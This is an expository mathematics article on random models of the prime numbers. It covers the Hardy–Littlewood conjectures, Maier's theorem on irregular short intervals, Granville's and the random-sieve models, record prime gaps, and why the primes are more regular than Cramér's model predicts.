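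Viggo Brun had proved by 1920 that the number of twin prime pairs up to N is at most a constant times N/log²N, so no undiscovered correlation can make them vastly more common than predicted, but one could still make them rarer. Suppose that beyond some point, whenever n and n+2 both had no small prime factors, one of them had an even number of prime factors and the other an odd number. There would be no more twin primes, because both members of a twin pair have an odd number of prime factors, namely one. Yet the singular series would be unchanged, because none of its factors depends on how many large prime factors a number has.

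The counts show that nothing like this happens up to 10¹⁸. Beyond that, the reason to doubt it is that nobody knows of a mechanism that would produce it. This is a good reason to believe the formula, but it differs in kind from the reasons for the factors 2, 0.75 and 0.9375, each of which follows from a theorem about remainders. Hardy and Littlewood ended the paper by conceding that all their speculations might turn out to be ill-founded.

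### The conjecture that came from a table

The same paper is the source of another well-known conjecture, and the two cannot both be true. It is that

π(x + y) ≤ π(x) + π(y)

for all x and y of at least 2. In other words, no interval of y consecutive numbers beyond the start contains more primes than the numbers from 1 to y. Hardy and Littlewood wrote of the largest number of primes that intervals of a given length contain infinitely often, and said that the primes below 200 suggested the bound "forcibly". They had no heuristic argument for it, and said that their methods threw no light on upper bounds.

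They looked at how close an interval might come to the bound. If the tuples conjecture is true, infinitely many intervals of one million numbers contain at least 76,501 primes. The first million numbers contain 78,498 primes, so the bound seemed safe.

In 1973 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the tuples conjecture contradicts Hardy and Littlewood's conjecture that π(x + y) ≤ π(x) + π(y) for all x, y ≥ 2. They looked for an admissible pattern that fits into y consecutive integers but has more than π(y) members. Hardy and Littlewood had built their pattern from primes on one side of zero. Hensley and Richards centred the interval on zero and used the primes up to y/2 together with their negatives. This gives more members because primes are more common among smaller numbers. For y = 20,000, the 1,229 primes up to 10,000 and their negatives make 2,458 members, while π(20,000) is 2,262.

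This pattern isn't yet admissible, because it contains small primes and may cover every remainder modulo some prime p. If we delete the members closest to zero until every remaining member is plus or minus a prime larger than p, none of them is a multiple of p, so they leave remainder 0 uncovered. Primes larger than the number of members require no deletions, because there are too few members to cover all their remainders. The primes in between are harder to handle, but Hensley and Richards showed that for large enough y, the deletions they require use up only part of the surplus of about 0.69 × y/log²y. The tuples conjecture then implies that infinitely many shifted copies of the pattern consist entirely of primes, and each copy violates the bound.

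Thomas Engelsma later found a much smaller example by computer, with 447 members within 3,159 consecutive integers, although there are only 446 primes up to 3,159. The tuples conjecture predicts that the first copy made entirely of primes lies among numbers with well over a hundred digits, so no search is likely to reach it.

The theorem shows only that at least one of the conjectures is false. Most number theorists reject the bound on π(x + y), and the evidence supports them. The tuples conjecture comes from an argument that accounts for every known correlation, and its predictions have matched counts a trillion times larger than those available in 1922. The bound came from a pattern in a short table. If the tuples conjecture is right, the bound is false, but the pattern would still hold in every table anyone could compute.

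## What did Maier prove, and why does Cramér's model miss it?

Cramér's model predicts that every interval near x contains close to the average number of primes, provided that the interval is much longer than log²x. In 1985 the German mathematician Helmut Maier proved that this is false. His theorem concerns the interval from x to x + (log x)^λ, for a fixed number λ. About one number in log x is prime, so we expect the interval to contain about (log x)^(λ−1) primes. The ratio of actual to expected primes is

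R(x) = [π(x + (log x)^λ) − π(x)] / (log x)^(λ−1).

Maier proved that for every λ greater than 1,

lim inf R(x) < 1 < lim sup R(x)

as x grows. In other words, for each λ there is a positive number δ such that, however far out we look, some intervals contain more than 1 + δ times the expected number of primes and others contain less than 1 − δ times that number.

In Cramér's model, R(x) tends to 1 with probability 1 whenever λ is greater than 2, so the theorem contradicts the model for all such λ. There is no conflict when λ is below 2, because some intervals of that length are empty by chance in the model. Granville, in *Sums of Multiplicative Functions*, recalls that most researchers had expected a limit of 1 for λ above 2, whether or not they trusted Cramér's model.

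### A 12% error in the sieve

One symptom of the problem was known long before 1985. The sieve of Eratosthenes finds the primes up to x by crossing out the multiples of every prime up to √x. Treating divisibility by these primes as independent gives a density that is slightly too high, and a theorem of Franz Mertens gives the exact factor. Over the primes up to z, the product of (1 − 1/p) is about e^(−γ)/log z, where γ = 0.5772… is Euler's constant. Setting z = √x gives

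2e^(−γ)/log x ≈ 1.123/log x.

The true density is 1/log x, so the assumption of independence gives 12% too many primes.

Hardy (1922) went through this calculation in a lecture, *Goldbach's Theorem*, and concluded that its assumption was illegitimate. He also noticed that Sylvester's formula for Goldbach's problem was wrong in just the same way, and thought the failure should deepen mathematicians' scepticism.

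Ford describes a variant of the sieve that helps locate the error. For each prime p up to √x, we choose a remainder and cross out every number up to x that leaves that remainder when divided by p. If we choose the remainders at random, about 1.123 × x/log x numbers survive. Eratosthenes' sieve always uses the remainder 0, and only about x/log x numbers survive. Both sieves remove the same proportion of numbers for each prime, so the difference must come from how the crossed-out numbers overlap. In Eratosthenes' sieve, the multiples of all the primes coincide at 0, so the numbers just after 0 are not typical.

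How, then, do Christiano and colleagues get the correct density from the same false assumption? They let f(x) be the chance that a number near x is prime, and set it equal to the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below x. When x increases by 1, the product gains a factor of 1 − 1/x if x is prime, which happens with probability f(x). On average, then, f falls by f(x)²/x, which gives the equation

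f′(x) = −f(x)²/x.

It follows that 1/f has derivative 1/x, so 1/f(x) is log x plus a constant, and f(x) is about 1/log x.

This calculation finds the density that a set of "primes" would need to match its own product, without using the actual primes. The real primes have density about 1/log x, but their product is only about 0.56/log x. If we stop the product at √x instead, the equation changes, but 1/log x still solves it. Requiring the density to match the product therefore hides the constant factor by which the independence assumption is wrong, and that factor matters in Maier's theorem.

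### Intervals where the small primes line up

The effect behind the theorem already appears among small numbers. There are 56 primes between 31 and 330. The ten numbers after each multiple of 30 (31 to 40, 61 to 70, and so on up to 301 to 310) make up a third of that range but contain only 14 of the primes, or a quarter.

This happens because a prime above 5 must leave one of eight remainders when divided by 30: 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29. In the long run, primes leave each of these remainders equally often. Only two of the eight, 1 and 7, lie between 1 and 10.

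For longer intervals the effect of 30 fades. A stretch of 3,000 numbers contains 100 full cycles of remainders, wherever it starts. For any fixed list of small primes, a long enough interval likewise contains many full cycles, so correcting Cramér's model for such a list hardly changes its predictions about long intervals. Maier's list, however, grows with x. The product Q of all primes up to z is roughly e^z, so if z is a fixed fraction of log x, Q is roughly a fixed power of x. An interval whose length is only a power of log x then covers a tiny part of one cycle of length Q.

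Suppose such an interval starts just after a multiple of Q. Every prime p up to z divides that multiple, so p divides the hth number after it exactly when p divides h. The numbers in the interval with no prime factor up to z therefore sit in the same positions as those between 1 and y, where y is the interval's length. We can call these numbers survivors, since they survive a sieve by the primes up to z. Every prime above z is a survivor, so an interval with unusually few survivors should also have unusually few primes.

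When y = z², the survivors between 1 and y are the number 1 and the primes between z and z². We can compare their number with the average for y consecutive numbers, which is y times the product of (1 − 1/p) over the primes up to z:

| z | y = z² | Average number of survivors | Survivors from 1 to y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 80,965 | 78,331 | −3.3% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 6.09 million | 5.76 million | −5.4% |
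| 1 million | 1 trillion | 40.6 billion | 37.6 billion | −7.5% |

As z grows, the difference tends to −10.9%. This is the error in the sieve again, since 1/1.123 is 0.891.

### The matrix

It remains to show that the primes follow the survivors. Nobody can do this for one given interval, so Maier averaged over many. He took a number X much larger than Q and arranged the numbers rQ + h in a rectangle. Each row is the interval from rQ + 1 to rQ + y, and r runs from X/Q to 2X/Q, so there are about X/Q rows and nearly all the entries lie between X and 2X.

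Now count the primes by columns. Column h consists of numbers that leave the remainder h on division by Q. If h shares a prime factor with Q, that factor divides every number in the column, and the column contains no primes. Otherwise h is coprime to Q. If φ(Q) is the number of remainders coprime to Q, and the primes divide evenly among them, each such column contains about

X / (φ(Q) · log X)

primes.

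The columns coprime to Q are the survivors between 1 and y. If we write y = z^u, the number of them is about ω(u) · y/log z, where ω is a function that the Soviet mathematician Buchstab studied in 1937. Multiplying by the number of primes in each column and dividing by the number of rows gives the average number of primes in a row:

ω(u) · (y/log z) · (Q/φ(Q)) / log X.

By Mertens' theorem Q/φ(Q) is about e^γ · log z. The two factors of log z cancel, and the average is

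e^γ · ω(u) × y/log X.

Since the expected number of primes in a row is y/log X, the rows contain on average e^γ · ω(u) times as many primes as expected. At least one row therefore has at least this average number of primes, and at least one has at most this number.

The rows have length z^u, which is (log X)^u up to a constant factor. To reach a shorter length (log X)^λ, with λ below u, we cut the rows into pieces of that length. Some piece must have at least the average row's density of primes, and some piece must have at most that density.

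The difficult step is proving that the primes divide evenly among the columns, because Q is so large compared with X. The classical result, the Siegel–Walfisz theorem, only covers Q up to a power of log X. Maier used a theorem of Gallagher, which works when X is a sufficiently large fixed power of Q, unless one of the Dirichlet L-functions belonging to Q has an "exceptional" zero very close to 1. Vaughan (2023), in *Math 571 Maier's Theorem*, explains how to avoid such a zero. At most one can exist, and it belongs to a particular divisor of Q. If we stop multiplying primes together just before the product becomes divisible by that divisor, the smaller product has no exceptional zero. This gives arbitrarily large values of z that work, though perhaps very few of them.

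Alpöge's computer-checked proof of November 2026 covers the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which rules out exceptional zeros. Granville notes that X = Q³ is enough under that hypothesis.

### How large the deviations are

For u between 1 and 2, Buchstab's function is 1/u. The survivors up to z^u are then nearly all primes, and there are about y/log y = y/(u · log z) of them. Between 2 and 3 it is

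ω(u) = (1 + log(u − 1))/u,

and beyond that each stretch follows from the one before by the rule that u · ω(u) has derivative ω(u − 1). The table gives a few values.

| u | ω(u) | Primes relative to expectation, e^γ · ω(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5000 | 0.891 |
| 2.5 | 0.5622 | 1.001 |
| 2.76 | 0.5671 | 1.010 |
| 3 | 0.5644 | 1.005 |
| 3.47 | 0.5608 | 0.999 |

As u grows, ω(u) approaches e^(−γ), about 0.5615, so the factor in the last column approaches 1. But Vaughan proves de Bruijn's result that ω(u) − e^(−γ) changes sign in every interval of length 1. So for any λ, there are values of u larger than λ that make the factor greater than 1 and others that make it less than 1, which completes the proof of Maier's theorem.

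The deviations are lopsided and mostly small. For λ just above 2, the method finds intervals with nearly 11% fewer primes than expected, but its richest intervals have only 1% more. By λ = 2.5 the largest deficit is about 0.1%. These are only lower bounds on how irregular the primes can be, since a particular row could differ from the average by more. Still, Cramér's model would rarely give an estimate that was far off for the number of primes in a long interval. The model fails because it predicts that the deviations vanish as x grows, when in fact they persist for each λ.

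### Why independent coin tosses miss the effect

Soundararajan gives a version of the argument that makes the missed correlation easy to see. He takes Q to be the product of the primes between (log x)^0.9 and (log x)/100, instead of all the small primes, and looks at an interval of length (log x)^θ just after a multiple of Q, for some θ between 2 and 2.7. If a number in the interval is h more than that multiple, it is divisible by three of these primes only if h is. The product of any three of them is larger than (log x)^2.7, and h is smaller than that, so no number in the interval is divisible by three of them.

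Elsewhere some numbers are. The reciprocals of these primes add up to about L = log(10/9), or 0.105. If we subtract the multiples of each prime and add back the multiples of each pair, the proportion of numbers in the special interval that none of the primes divides is

1 − L + L²/2 ≈ 0.90019.

In a typical interval the sum continues with −L³/6 and further terms, and comes to 0.9. The special interval therefore has about 0.02% more survivors, and this difference doesn't shrink as x grows.

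Cramér's model tosses a separate coin for each number, with odds that depend only on the number's size. It therefore treats the numbers just after a multiple of Q like any others of about the same size. In *An Uncertainty Principle for Arithmetic Sequences*, Granville and Soundararajan note that, with probability 1, randomly chosen subsets of the integers show no irregularities of Maier's type. But a little arithmetic structure is enough to produce irregularities. For small ε, the numbers n with no prime factor between (log n)^(1−ε) and log n make up a proportion 1 − ε of all numbers, yet every subset of them, including the primes, is poorly distributed. Granville's modified model accounts for such structure by tossing coins only for numbers without small prime factors.

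Maier's theorem does not contradict the tuples conjecture, because the conjecture counts patterns over all n up to x, and very few of these n lie just after a multiple of a large Q. Gallagher's argument for the Poisson law is also unaffected, because it averages over all starting points. Maier's theorem does rule out stronger versions of the tuples conjecture that would apply to every interval as short as a power of log x.

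Pintz argues that mathematicians could have anticipated Maier's theorem. Buchstab published his work on survivors in 1937, a year after Cramér's paper. Anyone who had corrected the model for small primes and then looked at short intervals could have predicted the same irregularities in the primes. Pintz also shows that a 1918 result on primes in fixed-step sequences can replace Gallagher's theorem in the proof. This requires making Q much smaller compared with X, which makes u larger and the deviations smaller.

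The prediction failed because of divisibility by small primes, the best-known correlation in the subject. The mistake was to trust the cancellation argument for lists of primes that grow with x. This failure is more worrying than overlooking parity, because Tao's advice to account for every obvious correlation would not have prevented it unless someone had also checked how far the accounting went.

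### Why the evidence had looked so good

In 1943 Atle Selberg proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that almost all intervals contain close to the expected number of primes once their length is well above log²x. "Almost all" means the proportion of exceptions tends to zero. His result was conditional until November 2026, when Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Selberg's proof bounds the average squared error over all starting points up to x, which limits how many intervals can have large errors. For intervals of length log³x, the proportion that miss the expected count by more than 1% must shrink at least as fast as a constant divided by log x. Maier's intervals are rare enough to be consistent with this, since in the matrix with X = Q³ only about one starting point in X^(1/3) follows a multiple of Q. Smaller values of Q give more of them. According to Granville, more than x/exp((log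 x)^c) starting points up to x are exceptional, for some c that depends on λ, which is many intervals but a vanishing proportion of the total.

Cramér's prediction applied to every interval, but Selberg's theorem and the numerical data were only about typical ones. Even a larger random sample would almost never have included one of Maier's intervals.

Even someone who looked at the right intervals would have had trouble seeing the effect. Near 10¹⁸, an interval of length log²x is about 1,718 numbers long and contains about 41 primes. That count typically varies by about 6 through chance. The largest deficit in the table above, 11%, amounts to fewer than five primes, and the 1% excess amounts to less than half a prime.

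Looking at larger numbers doesn't help much at first, because the deviations approach their limiting sizes slowly. The product Q of the primes below 1,000 has 416 digits, and its cube has 1,246. Around that size, a million consecutive numbers contain about 349 primes. If they start just after a multiple of Q, the expected count is about 11 lower, but chance would shift it by about 19. Averaging over many such intervals would remove the noise, but only someone who already suspected that multiples of Q were special would have thought to do that.

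For much longer intervals, Martin Huxley proved without any hypothesis that every interval near x of length x^c, where c is a fixed exponent above 7/12, contains about the expected number of primes. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, any exponent above 1/2 is enough. Soundararajan thinks it safe to conjecture that any positive exponent is enough. For lengths between powers of log x, where Maier's theorem applies, and the square root of x, nobody has proved which are long enough.

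### The same failure elsewhere

In 1989 John Friedlander and Andrew Granville adapted the matrix to disprove a prediction about primes in sequences with a fixed step q, such as a, a + q, a + 2q and so on. Each row of their matrix is such a sequence, rQ, rQ + q, rQ + 2q, …, starting at a multiple of Q. An analogue of Cramér's model predicts that the primes up to x divide about evenly among the possible values of a for every q up to x/(log x)^B, for any fixed B above 2, even though the largest steps leave only about (log x)^B terms below x. Friedlander and Granville proved that for every B, some of these sequences contain a fixed percentage more primes than expected, and others a fixed percentage fewer. They also refuted a conjecture that the errors would be small when averaged over all steps up to x/(log x)^B.

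Granville and Soundararajan then showed that the primes are one example of a general "uncertainty principle". Counting the primes in Maier's matrix by rows and by columns must give the same total. If short intervals and fixed-step sequences both contained the expected number of primes, the survivors between 1 and y would have to be as common as in a typical interval, but they aren't. So at least one kind of regularity must fail. In Maier's case, theorems about fixed-step sequences guarantee regularity in the columns, so the irregularity must be in the rows.

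The principle also applies to many other sets. Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley had already shown that sums of two squares are distributed irregularly in some short intervals. Soundararajan reports that no choice of about half of the primes is distributed evenly enough in fixed-step sequences to avoid the limitations that Friedlander and Granville found. Cramér's model thus fails mostly because of how sieving works rather than because of any deeper property of the primes.

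Granville and Soundararajan also disproved a sharper prediction, that the error in the number of primes in an interval of length y is never much more than √y. It fails for some intervals as long as exp((log x)^(1/2−ε)), for any small ε. These intervals are longer than any power of log x, but their errors need not be a fixed percentage of the count.

Pandey and Woo (2023), in *Small Scale Distribution of Linear Patterns of Primes*, extended Maier's theorem from single primes to patterns of primes such as x, x + y, x + 2y, x + 3y. They let x and y each run over an interval of length (log X)^λ and found that, for every λ above 1, some of the resulting boxes contain more patterns than expected by a fixed percentage, and others contain fewer. The factor e^γ · ω(u) enters once for each prime in the pattern, so longer patterns can deviate by more than Maier's single primes do, and by an arbitrarily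 large factor as their length grows.

Pandey and Woo rely on a theorem of Ben Green and Terence Tao that proves the Hardy–Littlewood formula for patterns of this kind. The theorem doesn't cover twin primes, for which the formula is still a conjecture. For pairs, Granville describes a weaker result. For each exponent B and every sufficiently large x, there is some k up to log x for which the interval from x to x + (log x)^B contains at least a fixed percentage more primes p with p + 2k also prime than the formula predicts.

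## How has the model been repaired, and how large can prime gaps be?

In 1995 Andrew Granville proposed a repair to Cramér's model: sieve first and toss the coins afterwards. As Banks and colleagues describe it, the model handles the numbers from x to 2x in one block. We choose a cut-off A a little below log x, let Q be the product of the primes up to A, and throw out every number that shares a factor with Q. If φ(Q)/Q is the proportion of numbers that survive, each survivor n enters the random set with probability

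(Q/φ(Q))/log n.

The higher odds make up for the discarded numbers, so the overall density is still 1/log n. Near 10¹⁸, where log n is about 41.4, we could discard the multiples of the primes up to 37. About 14.9% of numbers survive, and each survivor has a 16.2% chance of entering the set, compared with 2.4% for every number in Cramér's model.

This accommodates Maier's intervals. Only survivors can enter the set, so an interval with unusually few survivors will tend to have few members. Banks and colleagues note that Maier's theorem also holds for Granville's random set.

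### Why the predicted record gap grows

In Cramér's model, a run of c·log²x numbers near x contains no primes with probability about x^(−c), wherever the run starts. But in Granville's model, the probability depends on how many numbers in the run have no small prime factors.

Ford works this out for runs that start at a multiple of Q. Let the run have length y = c·log²x. Because A is close to log x, y is roughly A², so nearly all the survivors are primes between A and y, and there are about y/log y of them. A typical run of the same length has 2e^(−γ) ≈ 1.1229 times as many. Each survivor stays out of the set with probability about 1 − (e^γ/2)·log y/log x, so the whole run is empty with probability about

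exp(−(e^γ/2)·y/log x) ≈ x^(−0.89c).

Q is so much smaller than x that it has x^(1−ε) multiples up to x, where ε shrinks to zero as x grows. The expected number of empty runs among them is therefore about x^(1−0.89c), which grows with x as long as c is below 1/0.89, or about 1.12. So the largest gaps should be at least about 1.12·log²x.

For c = 1.05, the expected number of empty runs is x^(−0.05) for typical starting points, which shrinks to zero, but about x^0.065 for multiples of Q, which eventually becomes large. The record gap therefore depends on a vanishing proportion of starting points. The figure of 1.12 is only a lower bound, because some other starting point might leave fewer survivors than a multiple of Q.

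### A sieve with random remainders

Banks and colleagues built a model that uses random remainders instead of a coin flip for each number. For each prime p, they choose one of the p possible remainders with equal probability and cross out the numbers that leave it when divided by p. A number n belongs to the random set if it is not crossed out for any prime up to a bound z(n). They choose z(n) so that the product of (1 − 1/p) over the primes up to it is about 1/log n, which matches the density of the primes. This makes z(n) about n^0.56. Stopping at √n, as the sieve of Eratosthenes does, would leave 12% too many numbers when the remainders are random. Near 10¹⁸, z(n) is about 13 billion, compared with one billion for √n.

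This model has Hardy and Littlewood's correction built in. If a pattern of shifts leaves v different remainders on division by p, a random remainder misses all of its members with probability exactly 1 − v/p. Banks and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the random set contains every admissible pattern of up to about √(log x) shifts as often as the tuples conjecture predicts for the primes, with an error of not much more than √x. (The shifts may be large, but not unlimited.)

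Granville's model predicts patterns such as twin primes less accurately, because its singular series includes only the primes up to the cut-off A. With A = 37, it would overestimate the number of twin primes near 10¹⁸ by about 0.6%, while Hardy and Littlewood's full formula is almost exact there.

### The unsolved sieve problem

The random sieve gives a less definite answer for gaps. Suppose an adversary wants to empty an interval of length y and may choose the remainder for every prime up to √(y/log y). Let W be the smallest number of survivors the adversary can leave. When y is around log²x, the product of these primes is tiny compared with x, so every combination of remainders occurs at many starting points up to x, including the adversary's best one. The largest gaps should begin there. Banks and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the largest gap in their random set is about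 the largest y for which

W · log y ≤ 1.1229 · log²x.

They showed that the largest gap in Granville's model obeys the same rule.

Nobody knows W. If the adversary picks remainder 0 every time, the survivors are essentially the primes up to y, so W is at most about y/log y. This can be the best choice in very small cases. For example, any ten consecutive numbers include at least two that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the numbers from 1 to 10 include exactly two, 1 and 7. If remainder 0 is also essentially the best choice for large y, the largest gap is about 1.12·log²x.

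But the best proven lower bound for W is only about 4y·log log y/log²y. If W were near that bound, the largest gap would exceed 1.12·log²x by a factor of about log log x/(2 log log log x). This factor grows very slowly but without limit, so even the weak form of Cramér's conjecture, that gaps never exceed some fixed multiple of log²x, would be false. Most specialists expect W to be close to y/log y. Banks and colleagues list finding even a heuristic reason for this as an open problem.

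They found one way it could fail. If Dirichlet L-functions had infinitely many exceptional zeros, W would infinitely often be an arbitrarily small fraction of y/log y, and the model's largest gaps would exceed every multiple of log²x. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis for those functions would rule this out, but it wouldn't show that the adversary has no other good strategy.

### Large gaps without a random model

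Banks and colleagues also proved that any set satisfying a sufficiently strong form of the tuples conjecture must have large gaps, whether or not the set is random.

Inclusion–exclusion links patterns to gaps. To count the starting points up to x whose interval of a given length contains no primes, we begin with all x starting points, subtract one for each prime in each interval, add back one for each pair of primes, subtract one for each triple, and so on. If the intervals contain λ primes on average, Hardy and Littlewood's formula predicts that the total for sets of k primes is about x·λ^k/k!, and the alternating sum is about x·e^(−λ).

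The sum is small only because enormous terms cancel. For λ = 20, the largest terms are about 43 million times x, while the answer is about two billionths of x. A small percentage error in the count of some pattern would therefore be far larger than the answer. To control this, the theorem assumes that the error is smaller than x by a fixed power of x for every pattern that fits in an interval of length log²x and has up to a small multiple of log x/log log x members. Under this assumption, some gaps up to x are at least a constant times log²x/log log x.

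To remove the factor of log log x, they assume that Hardy and Littlewood's formula gives accurate counts, on average, for patterns with more than log x members. They call this assumption more speculative, with good reason. For patterns that large, the formula can predict fewer than one occurrence up to x, and Christian Elsholtz has constructed admissible patterns with at most a constant times log x members that never occur up to x. Still, the theorem makes it hard to accept the formula in a strong form and also believe that the largest gaps are far shorter than log²x.

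### Choosing what to condition on

| | Cramér | Granville | Banks, Ford and Tao |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance decides | Whether each number is in the set | Whether each number without small prime factors is in the set | Which remainder each prime crosses out |
| Density near n | 1/log n | 1/log n | 1/log n |
| Frequency of prime patterns | Wrong | Right in the limit | Right, with an error of about √x |
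| Maier's irregularities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest gap up to x | log²x | At least 1.12·log²x | At least 1.12·log²x |

The three models give the same density of primes, and so the same average gap, but their predictions for the longest gap differ by at least 12%. The longest gap can depend entirely on what happens after multiples of a large Q, which hardly affects the average. A model's success on averages is therefore little evidence that it is right about extremes.

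Granville's prediction also depends on where he stops the list of small primes. With a fixed list, the prediction goes back to log²x. If the list stopped at (log x)^0.8, the interval after a multiple of Q would have about 0.1% more survivors than usual, so starting there would not help. If it ran to several times log x, Q would be larger than x and would have no multiples in the range. A cut-off just below log x is about the largest for which every combination of remainders still occurs among the numbers up to x.

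That is a good reason for the choice, but it came from thinking about large gaps. Tao's advanced heuristic doesn't include a stopping point. The random sieve avoids Granville's cut-off but needs its own bound, which Banks and colleagues set to reproduce a density they already knew. Reassuringly, their main results still hold if the primes well below log x always cross out remainder 0, as they do in the actual primes.

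### The record gaps

Caldwell's *Table of Known Maximal Gaps* lists the record gaps, those longer than any gap between smaller primes. Robert Smith and Brian Kehrig found the latest, a gap of 1,854 after the prime 101,412,319,996,363,309,069. (Caldwell gives 1,853 because he counts the composite numbers between the primes.) Confirming a record requires checking all the smaller primes, so exhaustive searches have now passed 10²⁰. A few of the 85 records appear below beside the predictions. The refined formula, log p·(log p − log log p), is Cramér's prediction with its next term included.

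| Prime before the gap, p | Gap | Refined formula | log²p | 1.12·log²p | Gap/log²p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 492,113 | 114 | 138 | 172 | 193 | 0.66 |
| 436,273,009 | 282 | 336 | 396 | 444 | 0.71 |
| 738,832,927,927 | 540 | 656 | 747 | 839 | 0.72 |
| 1,693,182,318,746,371 | 1,132 | 1,105 | 1,230 | 1,381 | 0.92 |
| 1,425,172,824,437,699,411 | 1,476 | 1,591 | 1,747 | 1,962 | 0.84 |
| 101,412,319,996,363,309,069 | 1,854 | 1,946 | 2,122 | 2,383 | 0.87 |

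Past the first few primes, the largest known ratio of gap to log²p is still the 0.92 found in 1999, and the newest record gap has the second largest. Taken at face value, the table favours Cramér, because none of these gaps reaches log²p, let alone 1.12·log²p, and the refined formula fits best.

But the smaller terms in these predictions are too large for the table to distinguish the two constants. Near 10²⁰, their predictions differ by about 260. The correction in the refined formula is already 176, and chance would typically move the record by another 60 or so in Cramér's model. For Granville's model, Ford finds that the next term is of order log²x/log log x, which is about 550 at this height, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the cut-off. In his 2018 slides, he left it as a project to work out that term and compare it with the data.

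The mechanism behind the 1.12, in which multiples of Q favour long gaps, does not yet operate near 10¹⁸. There log²x is about 1,718, and Q is the product of the primes up to 37. The first 1,718 numbers after a multiple of Q include 257 survivors, while a typical run of that length has between 255 and 256. In the limit, the run after a multiple of Q should have 11% fewer survivors than a typical run, but here it has slightly more. The shortage develops slowly and is still only 3.3% for numbers with more than 400 digits.

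Nobody can search numbers that large exhaustively, but people find long gaps among them by constructing promising places to look. In 2026 Mario Vojvoda found a gap of 59,724 after a 611-digit prime, which is more than 42 times the average gap there but only 0.03 times log²p. It is very unlikely to be the longest gap up to that point, so it is no evidence about the constant.

Tomás Oliveira e Silva, who computed all the gaps between primes below 4 × 10¹⁸, wrote in *Gaps between consecutive primes* that much more data is needed to tell which proposed growth rate is closer to the truth. Even searching a million times further probably wouldn't be enough, because the troublesome terms depend on log log x, which rises only from 3.8 at x = 10²⁰ to 4.1 at x = 10²⁶.

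### What is proved about large gaps

Since Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, Cramér's upper bound of a constant times √p·log p holds unconditionally.

Nearly every proof of a lower bound since the 1930s solves a covering puzzle. The puzzle is to choose one remainder for each prime up to x so that every number from 1 to y leaves the chosen remainder when divided by at least one of those primes. The Chinese remainder theorem then turns the solution into y consecutive composite numbers of size roughly e^x. In the classical solution, as Freiberg describes it, choosing remainder 0 for the smallest primes and for a range of larger ones leaves uncovered only primes and numbers whose prime factors are all medium-sized. The medium-sized primes then cover as many of these as possible. Finally, each number still uncovered is assigned its own large prime from a set reserved for this step.

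The table gives the factor by which the largest gap up to X exceeds the average gap, log X, ignoring constant factors. L₂ stands for log log X, L₃ for log L₂ and L₄ for log L₃.

| Year | Proof | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Westzynthius | L₃/L₄ |
| 1935 | Erdős | L₂/L₃² |
| 1938 | Rankin | L₂L₄/L₃² |
| 2014 | Ford, Green, Konyagin, Maynard and Tao | L₂L₄/L₃ |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | L₂/L₄ |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | L₂²L₄/L₃² |
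| | Predicted by the random models | at least log X |

For 76 years after Rankin, mathematicians improved only the constant in front of his formula, and Erdős offered $10,000 for a proof that it could be arbitrarily large. The 2014 proofs made each reserve prime cover many leftover numbers. Two OpenAI models improved the bound in 2026, each by changing a different part of the method. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the early remainders at random with a bias towards 0. This leaves more composite numbers uncovered, but in a pattern regular enough for the reserve primes to cover them in groups.

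GPT-6 Astra's proof, which OpenAI published with a complete version in Lean, begins with a nearly classical sieve. It then shifts the whole interval by multiples of the product of the primes up to x, which preserves the divisibility already arranged. To prove that some shift makes every leftover number divisible by a prime larger than x, it gives each shift a weight and shows that the weighted average number of leftovers without such a divisor is below 1.

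For X with a million digits, Astra's factor is about 29 before the unknown constant, while the random models predict at least 2.3 million. Better solutions to the covering puzzle are unlikely to eliminate this difference. Ford cites a 1990 conjecture by Maier and Carl Pomerance, which implies that even a perfect covering would give gaps of only about log X·(log log X)². That limit doesn't apply to Astra's method, which uses larger primes, but Astra's bound is still slightly below it. The only known way to derive gaps of order log²X is to assume the strong, unproved tuples conjecture that Banks and colleagues use.

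## Why are the primes more regular than independent coin flips?

Maier's theorem is about rare intervals where the number of primes is further from its expected value than it would be with Cramér's coin tosses. Over longer intervals, the number of primes is usually closer to its expected value than it would be with the coin tosses. A few years after Maier's discovery, Pintz noticed that this regularity also contradicts Cramér's model, and he published the argument in 2007.

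### The error in the total count

The calculation is simplest if each prime p counts as log p instead of 1. About one number in log x is prime, so the weighted count up to x should be about x. The error is the difference between this count and x.

In Cramér's model, the number n adds log n to the weighted count with probability 1/log n, and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution is 1, and the variance (the mean squared distance from the average) is

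(1/log n) × log²n − 1 = log n − 1.

The tosses are independent, so their variances add, giving a total of about x·log x. For the actual primes, the Riemann hypothesis implies that the squared error, averaged over all points up to x, is at most a constant times x. The model's typical error is therefore too large by a factor of about √(log x), which grows without limit.

Brent computed the squared error divided by x at each power of ten from 100 to 100 million. This ratio stays between 0.99 and 2.65 with no upward trend, while its average in the model rises from 2.6 to 16.4. At 100 million the error is about 12,000, compared with a typical error of about 40,000 in the model.

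In 1920, some 15 years before he published the model, Cramér proved the mean-square bound, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Brent says it is unclear whether Cramér ever noticed that the bound conflicts with the model.

The discrepancy is much smaller than Maier's, because it concerns an error that is already a tiny fraction of the count. But it holds on average over the whole range up to any large x, not just in special intervals.

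Pintz's argument uses the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved until November 2026, but his conclusion did not depend on it. If the hypothesis had been false, the error would have exceeded √x by some fixed power of x infinitely often, which is far more than the model allows, so the model would still have been wrong. Alpöge's proof shows that the model is wrong because the primes are too regular rather than too irregular.

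### Why better odds don't help

Granville's repair, which tosses coins only for numbers without small prime factors, does little to reduce the variance. A toss with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so for a fixed expected number of primes, the total variance is proportional to 1 − p. Near x = 10¹⁸, discarding the multiples of the primes up to 37 raises p from 2.4% to 16.2%, which lowers the variance by only 14%. To match the primes, the variance would have to fall by a factor of the order of log x, which is about 41 at this x.

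Pintz proved that no choice of candidates avoids the problem. We can choose any set of candidates between x/2 and x that includes all the primes, then toss a coin for each with the odds adjusted to give the right density. The variances of independent tosses add, so the total is low enough only if every toss is nearly certain, with a probability of at least 1 − C/log x for some constant C. The set then contains at most about x/log² x composite numbers, up to a constant factor, and about x/(2 log x) primes, so writing it down would require already knowing nearly all the primes.

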